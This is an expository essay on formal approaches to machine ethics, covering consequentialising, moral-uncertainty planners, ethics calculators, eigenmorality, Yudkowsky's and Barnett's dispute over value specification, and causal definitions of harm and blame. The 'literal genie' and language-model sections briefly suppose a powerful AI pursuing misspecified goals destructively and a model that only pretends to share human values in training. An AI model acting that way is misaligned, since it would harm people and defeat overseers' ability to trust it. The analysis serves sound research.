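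In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argued that the construction has limits if "consequentialism" keeps its usual meaning of maximising the good. That meaning excludes a theory that gives Ann and Bob different rankings, because the good is supposed to be the same for everyone. It also excludes a theory that allows dilemmas in which every option is wrong. If there are finitely many options and the ranking is complete and transitive, at least one option ranks highest and is therefore right under the maximising rule.

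Brown's remaining condition requires verdicts to be consistent across different choices. A case Joe Horton published later shows how verdicts can fail this condition. Two children are trapped, and you can do nothing, lose your arms saving one child, or lose your arms saving both. Many people think that doing nothing is permissible, because the sacrifice is so large, but that saving only one child is wrong. If you could save only one, however, saving that child and doing nothing would both be permissible. A fixed ranking would have to make doing nothing equal to saving one and equal to saving both. Saving one and saving both would then be equal, so saving only one could not be wrong.

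If the ranking could change with the options as well as with the agent, the construction could accommodate this theory too, but then calling a theory consequentialist would rule out very little. Portmore replies that the rankings are not arbitrary, because they should reflect how much reason each agent has to want each outcome.

The construction builds the ranking from the theory's verdicts, so it doesn't help a programmer find those verdicts. The theorem on utility functions in the opening section has the same limitation.

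### Combining theories under uncertainty

Designers may also be unsure which moral theory is right, or have to satisfy people who disagree. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, 2025) built a planner that applies several theories to sequences of actions with uncertain results. The people responsible for the system choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed, and higher-ranked theories take priority.

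The planner settles conflicts between theories of equal rank using an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It looks back from each possible outcome and checks whether someone could fairly criticise the plan that led there. A theory supports a criticism if another plan could have led to a better outcome by that theory's standards and also looked better beforehand. For example, a company that tries to develop a life-saving drug and fails can't be fairly criticised if the attempt looked worthwhile beforehand. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total probability of justified criticism across the theories.

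Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the next two hours, so his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. With each death scored at −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. A utilitarian therefore favours stealing, but waiting is the better choice under a theory that forbids any theft.

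Suppose the two theories rank equally and these are the only plans. If Hal waits, there is a 0.84 probability that he dies and the plan is open to utilitarian criticism. If he steals, the plan is open to criticism under the other theory whatever happens, so the probability is 1. The planner selects waiting because it is less likely to be open to criticism.

With this method, no one has to decide how many deaths are as bad as one theft, but the result may not reflect how much is at stake. If each death counted as −10,000 instead of −10, the probabilities of criticism would still be 0.84 and 1, and Hal would still have to wait. Ranking utilitarianism first would require him to steal, but it would require this even if the expected benefit were tiny.

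Kolker and colleagues also ran a longer version with 10-minute steps, in which Hal might be arrested on the way or leave money for Carla. They replaced utilitarianism with one theory that counted only Hal's interests and another that counted only Carla's. When these two ranked equally with the ban on theft, the planner chose a plan that could include stealing. Hal might die or be caught before he found the insulin, so theft was no longer certain and the plan drew less criticism under the ban. When the researchers dropped the ban and put Carla's interests above Hal's, the planner chose a plan with no expected loss to her.

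## An ethics calculator, eigenmorality and the complexity of values

The planner that judged Hal's theft takes its moral theories from the people who run it. Some writers outside academic journals have tried to write the whole formula themselves. One detailed attempt is an "ethics calculator" that its author published on the forum LessWrong and revised in January 2024. The author wants to build it into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle roughly any task a person can.

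### Adding up value built and destroyed

The calculator scores each available action by the value it would probably build or destroy in the long run, then selects the one with the highest total. Value means net "positive" experiences, much as in Bentham's utilitarianism, though the total also includes the value of upholding rights. The inputs are 33 kinds of change that destroy value, such as deaths, unwanted pain, damaged property and violated rights, and 22 that build it, such as repairs, paid work, welcome pleasures and taking responsibility.

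The author chose the weights to match their own intuitions. Each step on the pain scale multiplies the weight by ten, and a year of pain at level 7 weighs as much as a death. The value of a life depends partly on how much the person is likely to earn, so rich people's lives generally count for more than poor people's. The author admits that this may seem unfair but argues that money helps to build value.

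A sum of this kind can easily count the same thing twice. Suppose a life is worth 1 and a rescue would do 1.5 units of damage. If the calculator adds 1 to the rescue's score for the life saved and also subtracts 1 from inaction's score for the life lost, the life makes a difference of 2, which outweighs the damage, so the rescue ranks higher. If it counts the life only once, the difference is 1, and inaction ranks higher. The first version avoided this problem by setting "do nothing" at zero and measuring every other option against it. The revised version scores inaction like any other option, so to avoid double counting, its lists no longer include any gain that is merely the absence of a listed loss.

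Entries on the same side can still overlap. Arson counts as damage to property, a violation of the owner's property right, a bad example and an act against the arsonist's conscience. The total depends on whether these are four separate harms or one harm described in four ways.

### From value to conscience

The author later gave up using the sum on its own to make decisions. The sum came with a special rule for choices that involve rights violations, but almost any choice carries some small risk of one, so it was unclear when the rule applied. The sum also allowed trades that the author found repugnant, such as torturing one person to bring enough happy people into existence. On the pain scale, level 1 has a millionth of the weight of level 7, so if weight is proportional to time, about 32 trillion one-second pinches at level 1 would count as being as bad as a death, yet the author would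 pinch any number of people rather than kill one.

The replacement, described on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a "conscience calculator". It lists ways in which an action could breach a good conscience and gives each a weight. A machine would pursue whatever goal it had, but would choose a plan with no breaches or, if no such plan existed, the plan whose breaches had the lowest total weight. The breaches fall into two main levels. No number of lower-level breaches, such as lying and stealing, can outweigh one upper-level breach, such as murder, child abuse or torturing an animal.

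Strict priority between levels prevents the trade between pinches and deaths but creates another problem. Failing to save someone in front of you when you could do so with little sacrifice is an upper-level breach, while failing to save someone far away is a lower-level one. A machine that applied this literally would save one person in front of it over a million far away. The author replies that people trust those who help whoever is in front of them, and that trust builds value, but this hardly seems enough to outweigh a million lives.

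Uncertainty about the boundary between the levels also causes a problem. To blur the boundary, the author would put 1% of the weight of an hour of moderate pain in the upper level if there is a 1% chance that it belongs there. But any amount of upper-level weight counts for more than any amount of lower-level weight, so that 1% makes the hour of pain worse than any number of thefts.

### The right-to-life equation

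Within the upper level, the author gives an equation for the weight of violating someone's right to life:

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

Here h is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and c is their share of the responsibility for being there. People who endanger others get high values of both, even if they are in no danger themselves. Letting a typical person die has a weight of 1, so w is roughly the number of deaths the machine should allow rather than kill this person.

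| Person | h | c | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by who would be hard to drag into the danger | 0.001 | 0.5 | about 90,900 |
| Person in danger purely through bad luck | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Highly distracted driver about to hit someone | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 3 |
| Attacker acting on impulse | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Attacker who planned it | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.001 |

Suppose a machine can take control of a car whose distracted driver is about to run over some pedestrians, and the only way to save them is to hit a barrier and kill the driver. The driver's weight is just over 3, so the machine lets three pedestrians die but kills the driver to save four. If the driver is aiming at the pedestrians, the machine kills the driver to save even one. If it assigns an even chance to the driver being distracted or acting on a malicious impulse, it averages the two weights to get about 1.5, so it kills the driver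 only if that saves at least two pedestrians.

These answers come from the author's intuitions, because the author set h and c for wrongdoers by asking how many innocent people it would feel right to let die before killing the wrongdoer. Lowering the distracted driver's c from 0.98 to 0.95 raises the driver's weight to about 6, so the machine would need seven pedestrians to outweigh the driver. Nobody could determine which value is right by investigating the crash.

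Writing the numbers down makes the intuitions easier to challenge. For example, a weight of 0.001 means the machine may kill someone, as a last resort, for deliberately exposing another person to a risk of death above 1 in 1,000. The author accepts this. A reader who doesn't can change the number they think is wrong and see what else changes.

### Scoring people by whom they help

In *Archive for June, 2014*, a month of posts from his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014) proposed a formula that computes its weights, so nobody has to choose them. He had the idea as a student in about 1997, when he learned how search engines could rank web pages. A page is important if important pages link to it. A computer can handle the apparent circularity by giving every page the same starting score and updating the scores until they settle.

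Aaronson applied the method to an equally circular definition of a moral person: someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. He called the result eigenmorality. Everyone starts with equal credit, and each round updates the scores:

new score of person i = sum over every other person j of (how often i cooperates with j) × (current score of j)

The cooperation rates form a matrix C. Once the scores settle into fixed proportions, each further round multiplies them all by the same number λ, so Cs = λs, where s is the list of scores. This makes s an eigenvector of C, and the procedure normally finds the leading one, which has the largest λ.

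Suppose Dora cooperates with Emil and Finn, Emil cooperates only with Dora, and Finn cooperates only with Emil. Dora's new score is then the sum of Emil's and Finn's old scores, Emil's new score is Dora's old score, and Finn's new score is Emil's old score.

| Round | Dora | Emil | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
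| 10 | 21 | 16 | 12 |
| Final share | 43% | 32% | 25% |

Emil and Finn each help one person, but Emil ends up ahead because he helps Dora, who has the highest score.

The designer still has to choose a scale for cooperation. If it runs from 0 to 1, refusing to help a bad person doesn't raise your score, and helping them never lowers it. If it runs from −1 to 1, people with bad records have negative scores, so refusing to help them raises your score and helping them lowers it. Aaronson calls the first version eigenjesus and the second eigenmoses.

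His former student Tyler Singer-Clark tried both on a tournament of simple programs playing the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each turn, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under eigenjesus, the program that always cooperated came first and the one that always defected came last, as the mathematics guarantees. Under eigenmoses, "tit for two tats" came first, a program that normally retaliates only after two defections in a row. The program that always cooperated ranked below the median because it also cooperated with the worst players.

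These rankings are plausible, but both formulas fail when a majority is cruel to a minority. Aaronson imagines that 98% of people are kind to each other and cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2% are kind to each other and hostile to the 98% in return. Both formulas rate the 98% almost perfectly good and the 2% almost perfectly evil.

An example with three people shows why. Suppose Dora and Emil always help each other and always mistreat Finn, who mistreats them back. On the scale from −1 to 1, their scores settle in the proportions 1, 1 and −1, so Dora and Emil earn credit for mistreating Finn. The matrix doesn't record who started the mistreatment. If every sign is reversed, so that Finn is good and the others are evil, the scores satisfy the same equation with the same λ. The procedure reaches the first solution only because everyone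 starts with equal credit and Finn is outnumbered.

A designer could add a record of who attacked first, but that would repair the formula with a moral judgment about aggression. Aaronson concedes that choosing between versions is itself a moral judgment, so eigenmorality can't be the ultimate basis of morality. He replies that search rankings also depend on their engineers' prior idea of importance and are still useful. The comparison only partly helps him, because people who search for a train timetable can tell when the top result is irrelevant, while the 98% in his example would see nothing wrong with their scores.

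### Why short formulas leave things out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objects to such schemes in general. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he describes people who think they have found one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe. He answers that people have many values, which do not derive from one another. A mother, for example, doesn't deduce from some deeper principle that she should love her daughter. Leaving out a single value could be disastrous, as in the old science-fiction story in which machines give people everything except control over their own lives.

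Yudkowsky offers a way to test whether a proposed principle is what its supporters actually value. Suppose someone says that a machine should maximise complexity, and that it would then encourage mothers to love their children, because family relationships are complex. If complexity were what mattered, a mother's love would be good only because it is complex, and anything more complex would be better. By citing the love as a benefit, the speaker shows that they already value it for itself.

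This argument works well against people who recommend a formula by pointing to its pleasant side effects, but less well against a utilitarian who thinks love matters only for the happiness it brings. Our desires have separate origins, but that doesn't prove that each is a separate moral value, since some may be mistakes. Similarly, one reader commented on the essay that when he compresses his morality into a few principles and they conflict with his original morality, he often decides that the original should change.

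A short formula can also have long inputs. Harsanyi's weighted sum fits on one line, but each person's utility function covers everything that person cares about. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to the formula and its inputs together, and it rules out a short definition of "utility" more clearly than it rules out adding utilities.

### The literal genie

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) tests simple moral theories with a thought experiment. A genie will return in fifty years, ask for a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. It has almost unlimited power and follows its instructions exactly, with no common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm think a sufficiently advanced AI would be similar.

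- Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill space with tiny digital minds that repeat one intensely pleasant experience.
- Told to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.
- Told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Existing desires conflict, both within one person and between people, so changing them is easier than fulfilling them.
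- Told never to harm a human, it would need an exact definition of harm, and would have no permitted option if every choice harmed someone.

Muehlhauser and Helm also doubt that a machine could safely learn principles from examples, as MedEthEx did. They repeat a well-known story about a neural network that the army trained to spot tanks in photographs. The pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. A machine that learned morality from examples could make a similar mistake, and a very powerful machine would create situations unlike any of its training cases.

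This test is much harder than the earlier proposals were designed to pass, because the genie searches every possible state. It will find states that have great pleasure but lack the other things we value, such as one in which tiny digital minds have replaced humanity. Oregon's commissioners applied their formula only to a list of treatments and could move any that looked wrong. Pleasure may also be a reasonable guide when people compare three holiday plans, because none of the plans is so extreme. The test relies on our finding the results repugnant, though, and a committed hedonist could accept the first one.

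Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show that every moral theory would fail, and they list many they leave untested, including Ross's duties. They end by recommending theories based on what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have. These theories, which include extrapolated volition, are still functions from states to values, though far longer ones.

Yudkowsky also writes in his essay that a utility function can have any number of terms. If the complexity argument is right, people won't be able to write a utility function for human values in a few lines, but a longer one could still exist.

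Programmers may not be able to write a long moral equation by introspection. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Few noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. If people misreport their reasons for a choice they made moments ago, a programmer can't expect to get a full list of moral values by asking people for one.

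### Whether language models already supply the function

A programmer doesn't have to write the function by hand if a machine can learn it from text. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) claims that language models have already made much progress towards learning it. He discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Helm had developed their arguments.

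Barnett separates two problems. The first is to specify human values by producing a function that measures how good any outcome is. The second is to build a machine that tries to bring about outcomes the function rates highly. He argues that MIRI's researchers used to describe both as hard. Nate Soares, one of those researchers, illustrated the danger with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares explained that the instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

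In Barnett's view, GPT-4 largely avoids that mistake. When people describe an outcome and ask whether it is good, it usually answers sensibly. He stresses that anyone can get these answers by asking, since a machine that understood human values but lied or stayed silent would be no use as a value function. He expected later models to be "about as good as humans" at this, and concluded that the complexity of values only shows that machines must learn them instead of having programmers write them in. How accurately language models judge moral cases is a separate question that experiments have tested.

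Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that critics had misread him. He said he had always expected a superintelligent machine to know what people want, and that his claim was about how much information someone has to put into its preferences, as opposed to its beliefs. He illustrated the amount with a figure of 13,333 bits, or that many answers to yes-or-no questions, and said that anything between a hundred and a billion bits would pose much the same problem. A model that correctly predicts that you want your grandmother carried safely out of a burning building shows that it knows this. For him, the larger question is whether a far more powerful machine would care about her safety.

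Others answered that language models predict what people want and also generally do what users mean when asked to do something. Barnett made this his main point when he restated his argument a year later. He asked Yudkowsky how capable a machine would have to be before it began to fail by taking instructions too literally, and he thought the theory would be hard to test without an answer. Another commenter suggested that developers can train models towards human values because models now understand those values before they are dangerously powerful. But several kinds of machine would give the same good answers in training, including one that was only pretending to share our values.

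This dispute matters less for an automated moral judge than for a machine that acts on its own. A judge has to report accurately which outcome is better, and it can do that without wanting that outcome. The two sides are close on whether a machine could do this. Yudkowsky says that even in 2007 he would have expected a superintelligent machine to predict people's answers about the grandmother at least as well as today's models do. But predicting people's answers is enough for a moral judge only if those answers are correct.

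A learned function is also harder to inspect than the conscience calculator. A reader who disagrees with the calculator's verdict on the distracted driver can find the 0.98 and dispute it. In a language model, any such weights are spread across billions of numbers, and no single number represents the driver's share of the blame. We can ask the model to explain its choice, but the explanation may have nothing to do with how the choice was made, as with the men with the swapped photographs.

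Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgment from the function. That seems right if people ask the model to rank a few options they have proposed, but wrong if a powerful planner uses the model's ratings as its goal, which is closer to the genie's situation. Suppose one plan in every 10,000 is a disaster that the model rates as superb. Someone comparing three plans will probably never see one. A planner that generates a million plans will have about a hundred of them, and if the model rates them above all the sound plans, the planner will carry one out.

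## Defining preference and harm precisely enough to compute

Harsanyi's weighted sum starts with a list of people and a utility function for each. A physical description of the world gives only the positions and movements of particles, so somebody has to work out which particles make up a person and what that person wants. An instruction never to harm anyone, like the one given to the genie, similarly leaves harm undefined. Researchers have tried to define both preference and harm mathematically.

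### Finding preferences in a grid

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) starts from preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Oesterheld replaces our universe with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states, such as on or off. A fixed rule determines the grid's next state from its current one. Everything in this world, including anything that has preferences, is a pattern of cells.

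To explain how we might tell what a pattern wants, Oesterheld imagines finding a very odd organism. We could put it in different surroundings and see which quantities it increases. But some quantities increase anyway. Entropy, a measure of disorder, rises with or without the organism, so a rise in entropy is no sign that the organism wants disorder. Oesterheld therefore asks what goal somebody would probably have had if they had chosen this pattern to achieve it. He answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

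P(u | s, i) = P(s, i | u) × P(u) / P(s, i)

- s is a structure, meaning a pattern of states on a finite set of cells, and i is the time step at which it exists.
- u is a possible utility function, which gives a number to every possible history of the whole grid.
- P(u) is the prior, the probability of the goal u before anyone looks at the pattern.
- P(s, i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent with the goal u would choose this pattern at this time.
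- P(s, i) is the overall probability of the pattern, found by adding up P(s, i | u) × P(u) over every u.
- P(u | s, i) is the result, which Oesterheld treats as the degree to which the pattern has the preference u.

Suppose a pattern of four cells sits next to a cell that works as a lamp. The pattern either has the goal of keeping the lamp on, with a prior of 0.1, or doesn't care about anything, with a prior of 0.9. Four cells can form 16 patterns, and an agent that doesn't care picks each with probability 1/16. If only one pattern keeps the lamp on, an agent that wants the lamp on is certain to pick it. The probability that this pattern "wants" the lamp on is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/16), or 0.64. If eight of the 16 patterns keep the lamp on, an agent that wants it on picks each of those eight with probability 1/8, and the probability that the chosen pattern "wants" the lamp on falls to 0.18.

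Oesterheld then adds up satisfaction over everything that ever exists:

total welfare = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s, i) × u(h)

Here h is the history being scored, and the Σ signs mean adding up over every time step i, every structure s that exists at that step, and every possible utility function u. Suppose the lamp goal scores 1 if the lamp stays on and 0 if it doesn't, while the goal of not caring always scores 0. In a history where the lamp stays on, the four-cell pattern adds 0.64 to the total for each time step at which it exists. The best history is the one with the highest total.

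### What the preference formula leaves open

Oesterheld leaves several of the formula's symbols without fixed values, the first being the prior. If the lamp goal had a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the pattern's preference would count for 0.14 instead of 0.64. He suggests a prior that favours goals with short descriptions in some programming language, as scientists favour simple explanations. This is reasonable for guessing what a creature wants, but the prior also affects how much the creature's wish counts. A simple wish to stay warm would start with a higher prior than a complicated wish to finish a novel.

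The probability P(s, i | u) depends on what a rational agent would choose, and decision theorists disagree about that. Some judge an option only by what it would cause, while others also count what choosing it would indicate about the world.

Oesterheld includes every structure in the sum, so he doesn't have to define an agent. Other preference utilitarians give moral standing to things that are alive, conscious or persons, but he doubts that anyone can turn these properties into yes-or-no tests on a grid. He relies on Bayes' rule to give rocks and empty space a high probability only of being indifferent.

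This formula may measure preferences incorrectly. Somebody who wanted to catch mice might choose a mousetrap, so the formula would assign the trap a preference for catching mice. Somebody who wanted a window opened would be unlikely to choose a paralysed patient's body to do it, so the patient's wish for fresh air might count for very little. The formula measures how well something serves a goal, which is good evidence of preference in a healthy animal but poor evidence in these two cases.

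The weights are also open, because this sum needs interpersonal comparisons just as Harsanyi's does. Oesterheld acknowledges the problem and sets it aside.

Adding up over all structures implicitly gives some agents more weight than others. A block of 20 cells contains more than a million smaller sets of cells, and each is a separate candidate. If we remove one cell from a large agent, the rest will often serve the same goals, so the sum probably counts the agent's preferences many times. It also counts them again at every time step, which favours agents that live longer.

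Nobody can apply the formula yet. It is defined on a grid, so someone would have to translate it into actual physics, and it would need the state of the real world down to the particles. The sums are infinite, so they may have no finite value or may depend on the order of addition. No computer could carry out the calculation exactly, even for a simulated grid. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, which is hard to check when nobody can compute it.

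### Harm as being worse off

Philosophers most often define an action as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so by this definition Alice did not harm him. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption.

The definition also counts some acts as harmful that seem harmless. Suppose Alice owns the clubs, considers giving them to Bob, and decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the gift, so by the definition she harmed him. Most people would say she only failed to benefit him.

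The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from such cases that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved concepts. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think the concept can be saved. They point out that philosophers of causation had already met pre-emption and found ways to handle it. Their definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that shows how it depends on the others. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

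- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, we switch the action to the alternative and see whether the better outcome follows. We may hold any other variables at their actual values. We apply this test to the robbery as follows.

1. The model has three variables: whether Alice robs Bob, whether Eve robs him, and whether he loses his clubs. Eve robs him exactly when Alice doesn't, and he loses the clubs if either of them robs him.
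2. In fact Alice robs him, Eve doesn't, and he loses the clubs.
3. Switch Alice's action to "doesn't rob". If nothing else is held fixed, Eve robs Bob and he loses the clubs anyway. The simple definition stops here and finds no harm.
4. Now hold Eve's variable at its actual value, "doesn't rob". Bob keeps his clubs.
5. Alice's robbery therefore caused the loss. If the default is that Bob keeps what he owns, the loss puts him below it, and Alice harmed him.

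Measuring harm against a default explains why Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs instead of giving them to him. Bob had no claim to the clubs, so his default is to have none, and Alice doesn't put him below it by keeping them. If Alice were a professional golfer and Bob were her caddy, and she had bought him a set every season for years, his default might be to get one. She would then harm him by keeping the clubs. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a customer who doesn't tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

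### Putting a number on harm

A moral equation needs an amount of harm as well as a yes or no. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use this formula:

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

Here u is the person's actual utility, u′ is their utility in the better outcome, and d is the default. If several alternatives pass the test for causation, the harm is the largest value the formula gives for any of them. Suppose a waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the customary tip is $20, so d is 0.2. If a customer has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04. If she leaves all $5, the harm is zero, because she could not have left more.

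Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the simple comparison but make its baseline explicit. They compare what the agent did with a default action. When utility depends only on the outcome, their formula is

harm = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The agent took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, and U gives the person's utility in each outcome. The first factor is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what actually happened. The second is how much better y* would have been than y, or zero if it would have been no better.

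This formula gives no harm in the robbery, because Eve robs Bob under the default action too. Richens and colleagues therefore offer a second version that lets the modeller count only some of the action's effects. If we ignore the effect of Alice's robbery on what Eve does, Bob would have kept his clubs, so the harm is their full value.

The two approaches give different numbers even in a simple medical case. Half the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments leave 80% alive, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer the first.

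| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed, Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with doing nothing. They count no harm from Treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway, but they count half of the deaths from Treatment 2, because those patients would have lived untreated. Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default and consider every alternative. They count everyone whom Treatment 2 kills, because the drug caused the death even if the disease would have killed the patient later. They also count the patients who die after Treatment 1 but would have survived with Treatment 2, who are 80% of the 20% who die, or 16% of all patients.

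Treatment 1 is less harmful by both methods. But Beckers and colleagues object that if doing nothing is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This matters because Richens and colleagues want machines to maximise expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where the designer chooses λ. Suppose only Treatment 2 is available and survival is worth 1. Treating scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and doing nothing scores 0.5, so a machine with λ above 3 would leave everyone untreated, and more people would die.

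Richens and colleagues would allow a different default where doctors have a duty to treat. If the default is Treatment 1, leaving patients untreated harms the 30% who die but would have been cured. They regard the default as part of the question, because an action can be judged harmful only by comparison with an alternative. This defends the formula, but the designer still has to choose the comparison.

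### Where the moral judgments enter

The choice of default can determine the verdict in Transplant, where a doctor could kill one visitor to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues assume by default that everyone continues in their current state of health. They conclude that operating harms the visitor and refusing harms nobody, so a doctor who minimises harm refuses.

Their formula doesn't clearly support this. The patients are currently alive, so dying puts them below that default, and operating would have saved them. Refusing to operate therefore harms all five by the definition. If being healthy is worth 1, being dead is worth 0 and each patient's present state is worth more than 0.2, refusing causes more total harm than operating. Beckers and colleagues get the verdict they want only if the default is health for the visitor and death for the patients. Those defaults will seem natural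 to someone who thinks that the visitor has a right to his organs and that the patients have no claim to them, but the argument over Transplant is mostly about whether that view is right.

The list of available actions is another moral input, as an example from Beckers and colleagues shows. An automated car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its designers assume that drivers need ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its driver. Suppose his utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If the default is that he is unhurt, the car has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict harm", which requires that the alternative wouldn't have left him even worse off. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car didn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

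The driver says he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had warned him. If we add "warn the driver" to the list of actions, and he is right about his skill, the car strictly harmed him. Besides the factual question of whether he could have swerved in time, we have to decide whether a manufacturer may leave out a warning because most drivers would react too slowly, which is partly a moral question.

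Richens and colleagues also have to decide which effects count. In one example, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2 from him. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same equations and the same ranking of outcomes. Most people would say Alice harmed Bob in the first case, while some philosophers say she didn't in the second. Richens and colleagues get both answers by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the first case and including it in the second. They justify this difference by Alice's reason for shooting, which is not in the equations.

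They regard this flexibility as an advantage over a single formula for every case, and give counterexamples to Beckers and colleagues' definition. In one, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer harmed him under the definition. But no rescue could have succeeded, because the first sharpshooter would have fired. Holding another person's behaviour fixed, which was correct for Eve in the robbery, gives the wrong answer here.

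In another counterexample, Alice again keeps her golf club, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding the club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, Bob's default has to be better than being robbed. But he is then below his default, and Alice's gift would have prevented it, so Alice counts as harming him too. The default kept Alice's failure to give the club from counting as harm when only she and Bob were involved, but it doesn't once Eve is added. Bob could have a separate default for each person's action, but setting those defaults would require deciding in advance what each person owes him.

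### The dispute over medicine

*Quantifying Harm* now exists in an expanded version, whose title page records Halpern's death in February 2026. In it, Beckers and colleagues discuss a dispute over how doctors should choose treatments for individual patients. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat if treatment raises the chance of recovery. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients who would have recovered untreated but die because of the treatment. Beckers and colleagues express the second view as a rule:

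treat if P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm)

Suppose half of untreated patients survive and 70% of treated patients do. Under the standard rule, a doctor should treat. If the drug saves 30% of patients and kills 10%, the second rule favors treatment only when λ is below 2. When λ is 0, the two rules are the same. Beckers and colleagues note that the second rule treats "no treatment" as the default, so their objection to Richens and colleagues applies here too.

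The rule also needs facts that an ordinary trial can't supply. The survival rates would be the same whether the drug saved 20% of patients and killed nobody or saved 50% and killed 30%. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the trial gives only the difference between benefit and harm. Researchers need assumptions about how the drug works to separate the two. So even with an agreed definition of harm, an agreed default and good data, a machine could be unable to calculate how much harm a treatment does.

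Further choices arise when harms fall on many people. Beckers and colleagues consider five million people who each drive to buy headache medicine, at a one-in-a-million risk of death. People tend to treat such a familiar risk as zero, and the formula can do the same by replacing each probability with a weight, in this case zero. But about five of the drivers will die, and a machine that used this weight would leave their deaths out of its total.

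Beckers and colleagues also suggest adding a fixed penalty if a policy's average harm to some identifiable group is much higher than the average for everyone. The designer has to list the protected groups beforehand and choose the size of the penalty and the gap that triggers it.

### Blame and intention

A judge of actions also needs to know how much the agent is to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the action taken with each alternative:

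degree of blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the action made the bad outcome than the alternative would have, or zero if it made the outcome no more likely. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, or zero if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's degree of blame is the highest result across all the alternatives.

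Suppose six people will die if no one pulls a lever. Pulling it won't save five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If pulling it has no downside, someone who does nothing has a degree of blame of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

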